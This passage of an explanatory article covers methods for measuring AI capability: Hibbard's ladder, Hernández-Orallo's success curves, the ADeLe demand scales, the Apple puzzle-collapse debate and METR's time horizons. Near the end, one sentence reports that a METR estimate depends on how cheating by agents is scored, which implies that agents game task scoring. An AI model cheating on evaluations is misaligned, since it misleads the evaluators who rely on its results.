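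From round 4 on, the agent always predicts correctly. The same argument works at every level. The agent never crosses out the real opponent, because its simulation of that opponent always matches what it observes. Each mistake eliminates at least one candidate, and the list is finite, so the mistakes must stop. The agent needs only a finite number of states to keep track of a finite list, so it is itself a finite-state machine.

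The same method also works against any finite agent. An opponent can simulate the agent, work out its next prediction and play the other bit, so the agent is wrong in every round. This opponent needs at most one more state than the agent, so an agent with s states can never get past level s. Every finite agent therefore has a finite score, but there is no highest score, because some finite agent can always reach a higher level. Hibbard contrasts this with José Hernández-Orallo and David Dowe's modified version of Legg and Hutter's measure, which uses a finite number of environments and so can't distinguish between agents above some level.

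Hibbard also compares agents at the same level by the number of rounds each needs before it predicts every opponent at that level without further mistakes. The agent that needs fewer rounds is more intelligent.

### What the ladder measures

On a similar ladder for the tree, an agent's level would be the greatest depth at which it always finds the goal. The agents with 10, 1,000 and 2,000 checks reach levels 3, 9 and 10. These levels keep rising as agents improve, whereas the weighted scores bunch up near a maximum.

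Hibbard's levels also distinguish difficulty from complexity. A complex opponent with a thousand states is still easy to beat if it plays 0 every time. But each level includes all the opponents from the levels below it, so passing a higher level is never easier than passing a lower one.

The ladder still depends on some of its designer's choices. Hibbard also describes a version in which the opponents are ordinary programs that are allowed more computing time at each level. To define the levels, he has to choose an order for the functions that describe how running time grows. *Measuring Intelligence and Growth Rate* (2021) accepts measuring an agent by how fast the running times of the competitors it defeats can grow, but calls Hibbard's way of measuring that growth "somewhat arbitrary" and surveys alternatives. Counting states is simpler, but it also uses one kind of computing resource as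 the scale of difficulty.

On the ladder, successes above the first level an agent fails also don't count. An agent that predicts every opponent except one with three states scores 2, however many larger opponents it can predict. In Legg and Hutter's sum, by contrast, failing in one complex environment barely lowers an agent's score. The ladder score also leaves out partial success at a level. In the tree at depth 10, an agent with 512 checks succeeds half the time and one with 1,023 checks succeeds 99.9% of the time, but both fail the level and score 9.

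An agent that made a random mistake in one round out of a hundred would score 0, because it would never predict even the simplest opponent without error. Hibbard suggests requiring an agent to be right in only a certain proportion of rounds, somewhere between half and all. At 95%, this agent could pass. It would still have to meet that standard against every opponent at a level, which a tester can confirm only by checking them all or by finding a proof, because testing a sample can only show that an agent fails.

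The most serious drawback of Hibbard's ladder is that it tests prediction instead of the ability to achieve goals. Hibbard defends this by citing Hutter's work, which treats prediction as fundamental to intelligence. One advantage is that an agent on the ladder sees its opponent's bit whatever it guessed, so it can't get stuck the way AIXI does with a dogmatic prior.

But Legg and Hutter had already objected to another test in which agents only answer questions, because "Succeeding in the real world requires you to be more than an insightful spectator". This criticism applies only partly to Hibbard's game, since his opponents react to the agent. Still, an agent can climb Hibbard's ladder without ever giving up a reward now for a larger one later. The playground slide requires that sacrifice, and an agent could predict perfectly what would happen if it climbed the slide and still stay at the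 bottom.

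## Hernández-Orallo's success curves: capability and generality as functions of difficulty

Hibbard's ladder doesn't count anything an agent can do above the first level it fails. José Hernández-Orallo, a computer scientist at the Universitat Politècnica de València, instead uses the results from every level and plots an agent's success rate against difficulty. He and his colleagues describe the curve with two numbers. Capability is the area under it, and generality is how closely the agent comes to solving everything up to one level of difficulty and nothing beyond it.

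A harder environment is a point further along an agent's success curve, so moving the agent there lowers its success without changing its capability or generality. This answers the objection from harder environments, provided there is a sound scale of difficulty.

### Difficulty as the complexity of a solution

If an environment displays a fixed list of a million random digits and gives the same reward whatever the agent does, its Kolmogorov complexity is almost certainly huge, but an agent that ignores the digits scores as well as any other.

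*A note about the generalisation of the C-tests* (Hernández-Orallo, 2014) therefore measures a task's difficulty by the complexity of the simplest policy that achieves an acceptable score. The environment's complexity is roughly an upper limit on this difficulty, since a policy rarely needs more structure than its environment contains, and it may need far less.

The idea grew out of the C-test, an earlier test in which people continue a series of letters. One item is a, a, z, c, y, e, x, and the answer is g, because the series alternates between a sequence that goes back one letter at a time and another that goes forward two. The program that generates a series also continues it, so the task and its solution have the same complexity. This is no longer true when an agent has to act in an environment.

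The C-test uses a version of Kolmogorov complexity, due to the computer scientist Leonid Levin, that also counts running time. Applied to policies, it gives:

difficulty = smallest value of [length of policy in bits + log₂(steps it takes)]

where the minimum is over all acceptable policies. This version explains why depth was a natural scale for the tree search. A policy that goes straight to the goal has to contain its address, which is one left-or-right choice per level, or d bits for a tree of depth d. A policy that checks every leaf doesn't need the address, but it may take 2^d checks, and the logarithm of 2^d is also d. Either way, each extra level adds about one bit of difficulty. If every leaf holds a prize, a policy can always turn left, and the only extra cost of a deeper tree is the time it takes to walk down.

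The threshold for an acceptable policy can matter a great deal. Suppose an agent has to guess a fixed list of a million random bits, one at a time. "Always guess 0" takes only a few bits to write down and is right about half the time, but a policy that is always right needs about a million bits. Hernández-Orallo considers avoiding a threshold by dividing each policy's length by its reward and choosing the policy with the lowest ratio. In his example, a one-bit policy that earns 0.42 has a ratio of 2.38, and a two-bit policy that earns 0.78 has a ratio of 2.56. This method therefore selects the one-bit policy, although one more bit would nearly double the reward. Another option is to accept only policies with the highest possible reward, but that maximum can be hard to calculate.

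### Difficulty from size or from other people's results

Finding the simplest acceptable policy is impractical for most real tasks, so testers need other ways to measure difficulty. One is the size of the instance, such as the number of things a test taker has to remember. Another is the share of a population that fails the item.

Item response theory, a family of statistical models widely used in educational testing, makes the second idea precise. In its simplest form, the probability that a test taker with ability a solves an item of difficulty b is

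P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b))

If ability equals difficulty, the probability of success is 50%. If ability is two units higher, the probability is 88%. The tester doesn't know ability or difficulty in advance and estimates both from a table of who solved which problems.

These estimates depend on who took the test. This matters little for a large, stable human population, but anyone can add a thousand copies of a program to a population of AI systems. Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues (2021), in *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence*, warn that many copies of an agent that solves only a few hard problems could make the other agents look unusual. Suppose nine of ten test takers solve item X and only one solves item Y. Adding 90 copies of a program that solves Y but not X changes the success rates to 9% for X and 91% for Y,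 so X is now rated as the harder item.

The ADeLe Team, a group that includes Hernández-Orallo, makes a similar complaint about the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research organisation Epoch AI built by applying item response theory to a collection of AI models and benchmarks. The index puts all the models on one scale, but that scale can shift as new models and benchmarks are added. A scale based on the tasks themselves avoids this problem, so Hernández-Orallo and colleagues prefer such a scale where they can find one.

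### Capability as an area

Let s(h) be an agent's average success at difficulty h. Its capability is

capability = ∫ s(h) dh

from zero difficulty upwards. Success is a proportion and has no units, so capability has the same units as difficulty. An agent that solves everything up to difficulty 5 and nothing harder has a capability of 5.

Each difficulty has its own place on the axis, regardless of how many items of that difficulty a test contains. If a tester doubles the number of hard items, the average score falls, but the estimated curve and the area under it stay the same apart from sampling error.

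For the tree searchers, the area is the sum of the success rates over all depths. For the agent with 1,000 checks, the first nine depths contribute 9 and the greater depths together contribute 1.95.

| Checks | Capability, in levels |
|---|---|
| 10 | 4.25 |
| 1,000 | 10.95 |
| 2,000 | 11.95 |

Doubling the number of checks raises capability by exactly one level. An agent with 2,000 checks does as well at any depth as an agent with 1,000 does one level shallower, so the whole curve moves one level to the right. In the weighted sum modelled on Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence, the same doubling added only 0.0003. Capability weights every depth equally, and the total is still finite because the agent's success falls quickly enough with depth.

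### Generality as the steepness of the fall

Agents with the same capability can have very different curves. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues therefore also measure how far an agent's successes spread beyond the easiest tasks. Let H be the average difficulty of the tasks the agent solves, with all difficulties equally represented. Then

spread = √((2H − capability) × capability)

generality = 1 / spread

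An agent that solves everything up to some difficulty, and nothing harder, has an H of exactly half its capability. The bracket is then zero, so the spread is zero and generality is infinite. If an agent loses some success on easy tasks and gains the same amount on hard ones, its capability stays the same but H rises, so its generality falls. The table compares three agents with equal capability.

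| What the agent solves | Capability | H | Spread | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything up to difficulty 5 | 5 | 2.5 | 0 | Infinite |
| Half of everything up to difficulty 10 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0.2 |
| Only the tasks between 5 and 10 | 5 | 7.5 | 7.1 | 0.14 |

The first agent is the most predictable, since anyone who knows its capability and a task's difficulty knows whether it will succeed. Someone who knows the same about the second agent can give it only even odds on any task up to difficulty 10.

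The 1,000-check and 2,000-check searchers have the same spread, which is 1.43 levels if each depth takes up one unit of the scale. The extra checks raise capability but don't change generality.

This differs from the usual idea of generality as doing about equally well in every subject. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues give an example in which two agents each solve 15 of 24 items, divided into six tasks. The first agent solves at least one item in every task, while the second fails every item in two tasks, so the first appears more general. But those two tasks may have been harder. When the items are sorted by difficulty, the second agent is reliable on easy items and weak on hard ones, while the first fails about equally often at every difficulty and never solves an item from one of the four subject areas.

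Generality in this sense still depends on which tasks are in the test. A program that solves every maze up to a certain size and no larger ones is perfectly general on a test of mazes, even if it can do nothing else. The measure supports a claim about general intelligence only if the test includes a wide range of tasks at each level of difficulty.

### People, rats and programs

Hernández-Orallo and colleagues applied the two measures to data on humans, other animals and machines. They normalised generality to run from −1 to 1 so that they could compare tests with different scales. An agent whose success doesn't vary with difficulty scores 0, and one that does better on hard tasks than on easy ones scores below 0. Four of their results follow.

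| Test | Test takers | Mean normalised generality | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mazes | 496 people | 0.31 | 0.03 |
| Letter series | 48 people, 12 programs | 0.41 | 0.32 |
| Recognising objects | People, macaques, neural networks | 0.54 | 0.92 |
| Remembering odours | 10 rats | 0.28 | 0.16 |

In the maze test, people had to find a route that collected as many dots as possible. Capability and generality were almost unrelated, so how far someone's success extended barely predicted how steadily it fell. About 13% of participants had negative generality. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues suggest that they may have used specialised strategies, such as always staying near the middle, that work for some mazes but not others. With only 23 mazes per person, a few careless mistakes on easy ones could also have contributed to the negative scores.

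The letter series give the clearest example of high capability without high generality. Two simple programs that look for regular steps through the alphabet had high capability, between 11 and 12 on Levin's scale, but were less general than most of the people. They solved some difficult series built on such steps but missed easy series that followed other patterns. MagicHaskeller, a program that infers other programs from examples and wasn't designed for this test, had capability and generality typical of the human participants.

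In the object test, a distorted picture appeared for a tenth of a second, and the viewer then chose which of two objects it had shown. Humans had the highest capability and the highest generality. Capability and generality were very highly correlated, but this is weak evidence that they go together, because the data covered a small range of difficulties and only eight groups. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues acknowledge that the experimental design may have produced the correlation.

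They also used the results to re-examine Spearman's law of diminishing returns, the hypothesis that a single general factor accounts for less of the variation in test scores among more able people. In their terms, the law predicts that generality falls as capability rises, and they found little sign of this. This doesn't refute the original law, because Spearman's factor describes correlations across a population, while generality describes one agent's curve.

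### People level with a simple learning program

The same paper revisits an awkward result from 2011. Hernández-Orallo and David Dowe had proposed a more practical version of Legg and Hutter's measure in 2010. They and three colleagues then compared people with Q-learning, a basic algorithm that keeps a running estimate of how much reward each action leads to in each situation. Both attempted interactive tasks built from abstract principles rather than human culture.

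The later analysis covers 140 experiments with each group. People and Q-learning programs had similar capability, but the programs were more general. This was a problem for a test of general intelligence, because the people could also do things the programs could not, such as hold a conversation, find their way around a town and learn a trade.

A likely explanation is that the test gave people little use for what they already knew. Abstract tasks are fair to a program that starts with no knowledge, but they also remove much of a person's advantage. If so, the scores may accurately measure learning in these small environments, but it would be a mistake to treat them as measurements of intelligence in general. Success curves don't correct that mistake, since they summarise only the tasks someone chose to include.

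### The same answers on a different scale

Hernández-Orallo and colleagues also directly tested how much the choice of scale matters. They took 419 programs that classify irises into three species by petal and sepal size, and measured each flower's difficulty in two ways. One was the share of its ten most similar flowers that belonged to a different species. The other was the number of conditions a decision tree needed to classify it.

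Both analyses used the same answers from the programs but different scales. The correlation between capability and generality was −0.32 on the first scale, meaning that more capable programs tended to be less general, and 0.11 on the second. The most capable program was a neural network on the first scale and a linear discriminant, a much simpler method, on the second.

Two difficulty scales can rank agents differently even when they put tasks in the same order. Suppose one agent solves every square maze up to 5 squares wide and none wider, while another solves 40% of the mazes at each width up to 10 squares and none wider. If difficulty is the width of the maze, the first agent has the higher capability, 5 to 4. If difficulty is the number of squares in the maze, the second agent has the higher capability, 40 to 25. Stretching part of a scale gives the tasks there more weight in the area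 under the success curve, so choosing the units of difficulty resembles choosing the weights in universal intelligence.

In some units, capability isn't even finite. If we measure difficulty by the number of leaves, which seems as natural a scale for the tree search as depth, success is 1,000 divided by the number of leaves. The area under that curve grows by about 693 every time the number of leaves doubles, so all three tree searchers would have infinite capability.

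As with weights, though, changing the units can reverse two agents' ranking only if their curves cross. The curves for 1,000 and 2,000 checks don't cross, so the agent with 2,000 checks never ranks below the one with 1,000.

Levin's measure makes the choice of units less arbitrary because it counts bits. It still depends on a reference machine, but less severely than Legg and Hutter's weights do, because changing the machine adds bits to the difficulty itself, whereas in their weights it adds bits to an exponent. However, the items in the original C-test differed in difficulty by only a few bits, so a change of machine that shifted difficulties by that much could reorder them.

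Low generality can also result from a bad difficulty scale. In the odour test, rats had to tell a new odour from one they had already met, and their success declined only slightly as the number of odours to remember grew to about 70. The rats may have been specialists, good with some odours and poor with others, or the number of odours may be a poor guide to what makes a trial hard for a rat. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues lean towards the second explanation, and treat average generality as a sign of how much of a group's behaviour the difficulty scale explains. That is sensible, but it means that using the same number to judge whether the rats are general is risky.

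### Demand scales for language models

Language models answer questions about law, chemistry and arithmetic, whose difficulty can't be put on a common scale by counting odours or squares. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, including Hernández-Orallo, use 18 scales instead of one in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025). Eleven cover cognitive demands such as logical reasoning and understanding other minds, five cover areas of knowledge, and two record how unusual a question is and how long a competent person would need to answer it.

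Each scale runs from 0 to "5 or more", and a written guide describes every level with examples. The language model GPT-4o used these guides to rate 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks, producing a collection called ADeLe (annotated demand levels). *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) explains that the ratings represent what a fully competent solver would need and don't depend on which AI models fail.

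A model then has a separate success curve for each demand. Zhou and colleagues plot its success at level 3 of logical reasoning, for example, using only questions whose other demands are no higher than 3. Otherwise a model might fail a logic question because the question also required difficult chemistry. They fit a smooth curve to the results and define the model's ability as the level where its chance of success is 50%. For curves of this shape, that level usually equals the area under the curve.

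One of their examples closely matches the objection from harder environments. Llama 3.1 405B, a large model from Meta, correctly answered 62% of about 3,800 questions that mainly required knowledge of natural science, and its ability on the natural science scale was 4.3. If a tester put 500 copies of every level-5 question into the test, the model's average would drop below 40%, but its ability would still be 4.3 because its success rate at each level would not change.

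Having several scales also helps explain individual failures. A model with abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales is likely to fail a question with demands of 0, 4, 1 and 0, because it falls short on the second scale. Its strength on the third scale doesn't make up for this.

Zhou and colleagues tested 15 models, from a small early OpenAI model that answered 10% of the questions to OpenAI's o1, which answered 84%. Scores on the knowledge scales depended mostly on a model's size. Models trained to reason at length before answering did better on logic, quantitative reasoning and questions about what other people believe, although only about 300 questions tested the last of these.

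### Do the demand scales measure difficulty?

The best evidence for the scales is that they help predict results on new questions. For each model, Zhou and colleagues trained a standard classifier to predict success from a question's 18 demand levels and a rating of how hard the answer is to guess. They compared this classifier with a language model fine-tuned to make the same predictions from the question's text, and with a classifier that used a numerical summary of the words.

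The table shows how often each method assigned a higher chance of success to a question the model got right than to one it got wrong. Guessing would give 50%. The figures are averages over the 15 models, weighted toward the more accurate ones.

| Questions to predict | Demand levels | Fine-tuned language model | Summary of words |
|---|---|---|---|
| New questions from familiar tasks | 83.9% | 84.0% | 80.5% |
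| Tasks left out of training | 81.0% | 78.8% | 74.0% |
| Benchmarks left out of training | 74.7% | 69.2% | 48.0% |

The demand levels predict success no better than the fine-tuned model on familiar tasks, but they predict it better on unfamiliar ones. A scale that described only the peculiarities of certain benchmarks would not have this advantage. This is stronger support than any of the 2021 scales had. It supports the question ratings more than the ability scores, because the classifier learned directly from each model's successes and failures.

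The levels rest on assumptions about people. As a rule of thumb, about a tenth as many people can answer a question with each step up a scale, so roughly one person in 100 could answer a level-3 question and one in 10,000 a level-5 question. Zhou and colleagues based this on how many people reach each stage of education, then extended it to the other scales. The scale therefore depends on the human population, though a model's score isn't affected by which other models they test.

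The number of people who can answer a question is also an uncertain guide to how difficult it is for a machine. Few people can answer a question about an obscure branch of chemistry, mainly because few have studied it, but a language model may answer it easily if its training data covered the subject. Conversely, models sometimes fail at arithmetic that most people can do.

The collection has few level-5 questions, and the best models still answered many of them correctly, so the data don't show the level at which those models' success falls to half. To fit the curves, Zhou and colleagues add an artificial point at level 20, where success is set to zero, and give it half of the total weight. Ability scores above 5 therefore depend partly on this assumption. Models have also improved greatly since the tests, and the ADeLe Team acknowledged in its 2026 update that newer versions are needed.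 Zhou and colleagues suggest rating the questions now marked 5 or more a second time, which would extend the scales without changing the lower levels.

The ADeLe Team argues that the initial choice of scales matters little as long as researchers check which ones predict performance. Zhou and colleagues report that six of their ratings predict almost as well as all 19. The team also argues that several demands predict success better than a single measure such as task length, which METR uses for its time horizons.

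But many sets of scales might predict individual answers about equally well and still rank the models differently overall. Among the 15 models, very large models are strong on knowledge and reasoning models are strong on logic, so their ability profiles cross. To judge which of two such models is more intelligent, we still have to decide how much weight to give knowledge relative to logic.

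## Language models on puzzles of growing size: what a collapse in success shows

A puzzle that comes in many sizes seems ideal for plotting a success curve, because the rules stay the same as the puzzle grows. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple (2025) tested AI models on four such puzzles and reported that accuracy fell to almost zero once a puzzle passed a certain size. They took this as evidence that the models could not reason in a general way. Critics replied that much of the collapse came from the test itself.

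### Four puzzles and where the models failed

The study tested models that reason at length in writing before they answer, including Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini. Shojaee and colleagues compared the first two with closely matched models that answer without writing out their reasoning.

In Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of discs from one of three pegs to another, one disc at a time, without placing a larger disc on a smaller one. In Checker Jumping, the player slides or jumps checkers forward along a line with one empty space until the red and blue checkers, equal in number, have swapped sides. In River Crossing, actors and their agents cross in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too. In Blocks World, the player rearranges stacks of lettered blocks.

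Each model made 25 attempts at every size, and a simulator checked each move. A solution with even one illegal move counted as a failure. Claude and the DeepSeek models could write up to 64,000 tokens, the word fragments that models read and produce.

| Puzzle | Moves in shortest solution | Size at which accuracy collapsed |
|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | 2^N − 1 for N discs | 7 to 9 discs (127 to 511 moves) |
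| Checker Jumping | (N + 1)² − 1 for N checkers of each colour | 4 of each colour (24 moves) |
| River Crossing | Grows roughly in line with the number of pairs | 3 pairs (11 moves) |
| Blocks World | Grows roughly in line with the number of blocks | By about 30 blocks |

On small puzzles, the non-reasoning models did as well as or better than the reasoning models. The reasoning models did better on medium-sized puzzles, and both kinds failed on large ones.

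At first, the reasoning models wrote longer reasoning as the puzzles grew. Near the size where their accuracy collapsed, they began to write less, although most were far below their token limit. This drop in length was largest in o3-mini and smaller in Claude.

Shojaee and colleagues also tested Tower of Hanoi and Checker Jumping with a solution procedure in the prompt, so that a model only had to carry it out. The models still failed at about the same sizes as without it. The Hanoi result is more informative, because the Checker Jumping procedure consisted of trying legal moves and backing up when stuck, so the model still had to search for the solution.

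"The Illusion of Thinking" concludes that large reasoning models "fail to develop generalizable reasoning capabilities beyond certain complexity thresholds", and that current methods may be running into fundamental barriers. It also acknowledges that puzzles are a narrow slice of reasoning tasks.

### Output limits, impossible crossings and programs

The best-known reply, Lawsen's *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), appeared within days. The short comment, written largely by the AI model Claude Opus, makes three main objections.

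The first concerns length. A move in Tower of Hanoi takes about ten tokens, so a 12-disc solution needs about 41,000 tokens and a 13-disc solution needs about 82,000, which is over the limit. But eight discs need only about 2,600. Lawsen's early draft assumed that models wrote out the complete list of moves again at every step, which would have reached the limit at six or seven discs, close to the observed collapse. After correcting this, Lawsen accepted that the collapse came well before the limit and argued that models were cutting their answers short. In one replication, a model stopped partway and wrote that it was doing so to avoid making the answer too long.

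Shojaee and colleagues answered in a revised version of their paper. With eight discs, the first wrong move typically came around move 40 or 50 of 255. A model that only stopped early would have left an incomplete list of legal moves, so early stopping can't explain these failures.

Lawsen's second objection is correct. With a boat that holds three, River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs, but Shojaee and colleagues had counted failures on those puzzles against the models. They left those puzzles out of the revised paper, and they point out that most models were already failing with three pairs, which can be solved in 11 crossings.

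The third objection is that models could solve much larger puzzles in a different format. Lawsen asked several models for a short computer program that would print the solution for 15 discs. The models wrote it with very high accuracy in under 5,000 tokens, whereas listing all 32,767 moves would have taken over 300,000 tokens. Lawsen ran too few trials for reliable statistics. Shojaee and colleagues reply that programs for these puzzles probably appear in the models' training data, and compare the request to letting a student use software in an exam that tests integration by hand.

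Writing a program that solves Tower of Hanoi shows that a model can produce a correct general method, which a list of moves for eight discs does not show. But the method is so widely published that a model could reproduce it from memory. A program for an unfamiliar puzzle would be much better evidence.

### A replication with solvable puzzles

Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, repeated two of the tests with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. To remove the pressure of a long answer, they asked for only a few Hanoi moves at a time and started each request from the position the model had reached. The model still began to fail at around eight discs. When two copies of the model took turns, they struggled with as few as four discs and often moved back and forth indefinitely without breaking a rule.

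The River Crossing results were very different. Claude had failed to get three pairs across in a two-seat boat, but Gemini had little trouble with a boat that size. With a four-seat boat, Gemini reliably took 100 pairs across in up to 200 moves. It did worst with four or five pairs and a three-seat boat.

The number of pairs is therefore a poor scale of difficulty. In a four-seat boat, one pair can stay aboard and ferry the others over one pair at a time, so nobody is separated from their agent. That routine is as simple for 100 pairs as for ten. With five pairs and three seats, no such routine exists, and the solver has to find one of a few safe sequences. A tester who plotted the success rate against the number of pairs, without noting the size of the boat, would see the rate fall and then recover.

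### How small errors add up

In Tower of Hanoi, the shortest solution for N discs takes 2^N − 1 moves, so each extra disc roughly doubles the number of moves. If a model gets each move right with probability p, and errors are independent, it gets the whole solution right with probability p^(2^N − 1).

| Discs | Moves | 99% accurate per move | 99.9% accurate per move | 99.99% accurate per move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
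| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% | 99.7% |
| 7 | 127 | 28% | 88% | 99% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% | 97% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% | 90% |
| 12 | 4,095 | Almost 0 | 2% | 66% |

A model that gets 99.9% of moves right solves the puzzle 88% of the time with seven discs and 2% of the time with twelve, although the rules and the method are the same. DeepSeek-R1 solved 18% of eight-disc puzzles, which corresponds to about 99.3% accuracy per move. At that rate it would solve 43% of seven-disc puzzles and 3% of nine-disc puzzles. The same small error rate produces all three figures, even though they look like a sudden collapse on a graph.

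*Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (Utsho, Ameen and colleagues, 2026) proposes that a model with genuine algorithmic reasoning should get worse gradually as puzzles grow, while abrupt failure suggests a reliance on rules of thumb. But the paper also gives the formula above, which is a problem for this proposal. Under that formula, success falls abruptly as the number of discs grows, even if the model applies the right algorithm throughout and makes an occasional slip.

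*A model of errors in transformers* (2026) offers some evidence for the slips. It keeps the puzzle at ten discs and varies how many of the first moves the model must give. The discs have shuffled labels, so a memorised answer doesn't help. Accuracy still collapses as the number of moves rises, and the curve fits a model in which small random errors accumulate.

### Whether the errors are independent

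In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) designed a task that requires no planning. They gave each model a dictionary that pairs common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. On every turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total.

Nearly all the models got the first turn right almost every time. But when they had to answer without written working, even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of getting through 15 turns without a mistake. Its accuracy on individual turns also fell as the task went on.

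To find out why, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the models' earlier answers. When all of these were correct, the smaller models were still less accurate at turn 100 than at the start, which suggests that length alone lowers accuracy. Accuracy fell further as more of the earlier answers were made wrong. Much larger models did well after a long, correct history, but they too did worse after errors. Without written working, one mistake therefore makes another more likely. Qwen3 models that worked through each turn before answering did not have this problem, even when every earlier answer was wrong.

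In another test, the models received all the words at once. Sinha and colleagues looked for the longest list each model could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. The table also shows the error rates these lengths would imply if errors were independent, and the score each model would then get on a list of ten words.

| Model | Longest list | Implied error rate | Implied score on ten words |
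|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 1 in 9,750 | 99.9% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 | 1 in 1,940 | 99.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 1 in 540 | 98.2% |

A test with short lists would barely separate these models, although one can handle a list 18 times as long as another can. The models may not manage the same lengths on other tasks, since a model can add numbers in any order, while each move in a puzzle depends on the one before.

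If errors are independent, a model with accuracy p per step has even odds of completing ln(0.5)/ln(p) steps without a mistake, which is about 69 steps at 99% accuracy and 693 at 99.9%. Without independence, average accuracy per step is a poor guide to how often a model completes a task. Suppose a task has 1,000 steps and three models each get 99.9% of steps right on average. The first makes independent errors and completes the task 37% of the time. The second always fails at the same step and nowhere else, so it never completes the task. The third is perfect in 95% of runs and gets 2% of steps wrong in the rest, so it completes the task about 95% of the time.

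*The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of AI agents on long tasks, calls independent errors "a useful null model, not an empirically confirmed law". The outcomes it describes are more like the third model's, where a run either goes well or goes badly off course, and nobody can yet reliably predict which.

### Later models, one move at a time

Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, found errors more like those of the second model. They gave language models the best strategy for Checker Jumping and asked for each move in a separate request, so earlier mistakes could not accumulate in the text. Most moves were almost always right, but on a few positions a language model was wrong more than half the time. These positions mostly differed between language models.

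Voting among repeated answers helps only with the first kind of error. A majority of three is right 97% of the time if each answer is right 90% of the time, but only 35% of the time if each is right 40% of the time. With voting, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 20% of puzzles with 13 checkers of each colour but 100% of those with 14. The larger puzzle takes more moves (224 rather than 195), but its solution apparently doesn't pass through positions that this model gets wrong.

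Pushkin and Abbé then had the models look eight moves ahead whenever their answers disagreed, and combined forecasts that started from neighbouring positions. GPT-5.2 now solved every puzzle with 13 to 16 checkers of each colour and 80% of those with 17, which take 323 moves. The models Apple tested had failed at 24 moves, but they had neither the strategy nor this software, so the improvement is not due to better models alone.

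Utsho and colleagues tested GPT-5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro Preview and four other models on nine puzzles, including all of Apple's except Blocks World. Accuracy still dropped sharply, often by more than 50%, beyond a size that varied from puzzle to puzzle. But the models in both 2026 studies date from 2025, so the results are weak evidence of what the strongest models released since then can do.

Language models can sometimes complete long chains of steps correctly. *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* (2026) has a model compute MD5, a standard digital fingerprint of a file, through 196 tool calls that each depend on earlier ones. The paper presents the result as evidence against pessimism about compounding errors. Repeating the basic arithmetic and comparing the answers helped make the calculation reliable.

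### What a fall in success says about the agent

If errors were independent and equally likely at every move, we could answer the objection from harder environments by measuring accuracy per move. A model would have the same 99.9% accuracy with five discs as with twelve, and would succeed less often with twelve only because the solution is longer. But the experiments show that real models have no fixed error rate. It can depend on earlier mistakes, the position and how the tester divides up the task.

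A fall in success therefore shows that a model can't reliably produce a particular answer in a given set-up, but not whether the model lacked a method, made a mistake while carrying it out, stopped early or faced an impossible puzzle. To separate these causes, a tester has to change one thing at a time, such as the length of the answer or the size of the boat.

One of Apple's less prominent findings comes closer to showing a failure of reasoning than the collapse does. Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes made more than 100 correct moves with ten discs but went wrong before move 50 with twelve. The shortest solution for twelve discs begins with the entire shortest solution for ten, because the ten smallest discs have to go to the same peg first. So Claude was failing at moves it could make correctly in the smaller puzzle. Neither the token limit nor the length of the solution explains that, and an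 agent that consistently applied the general method would be no less reliable over the same 50 moves with two more discs underneath.

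## METR's time horizons: turning falling success into a measure

A ten-disc Tower of Hanoi and a five-pair river-crossing puzzle share no unit of size, so a tester can't say which demands more of a language model. METR, a research nonprofit, puts very different tasks on one scale by measuring how long they take skilled people. An AI agent's time horizon is the task length, in human working time, at which it has a 50% success rate. If human time is a sound measure of difficulty, giving the agent longer tasks lowers its success rate but doesn't change its time horizon.

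### From human hours to a horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the method with 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. One of the shortest, identifying which of four files is a shell script, takes a person about three seconds. Fixing a bug in the input files for a molecular simulation takes nine minutes, and speeding up a program that tests trading strategies takes eight hours.

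To time the tasks, METR recorded more than 800 attempts by professionals, totalling 2,529 hours. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one professional succeeds in one hour and another in four, the length is two hours. Researchers estimated the length of 21 tasks that had no human times.

Each agent, meaning a model together with its harness, then attempted each task about eight times. An automatic scorer marked each run as a success or a failure, and Kwa and colleagues fitted a curve to the results:

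success = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log h − log t)))

Here t is the length of the task, h is the agent's horizon, and β sets how steeply the probability of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and the probability of success is 50%. Because the formula uses the logarithm of task length, each doubling of length lowers the log-odds of success by the same amount, whether the task goes from one minute to two or from four hours to eight.

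OpenAI's GPT-2, from 2019, had a horizon of two seconds, and its o3, from 2025, had a horizon of 110 minutes. Over that period, the horizon of the leading models doubled about every 207 days (95% interval 166 to 240 days). In a note on the method's limitations, METR (2026) estimated that the horizon grew about sixfold in the nine months after the paper, doubling every three and a half months.

More recent horizons are longer but much less certain. In a March note on modelling choices, METR (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes and warned that the choice of tasks alone often makes estimates uncertain by a factor of two in each direction. In June, METR (2026) estimated a horizon of about 11.3 hours for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, with a 95% interval of 5 to 40 hours, though that estimate depends heavily on how METR scores cheating.

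These hours measure how long the tasks take people, not how long an agent can work alone. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page of current results, notes that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

### Claude Opus 4.5 and the constant failure rate

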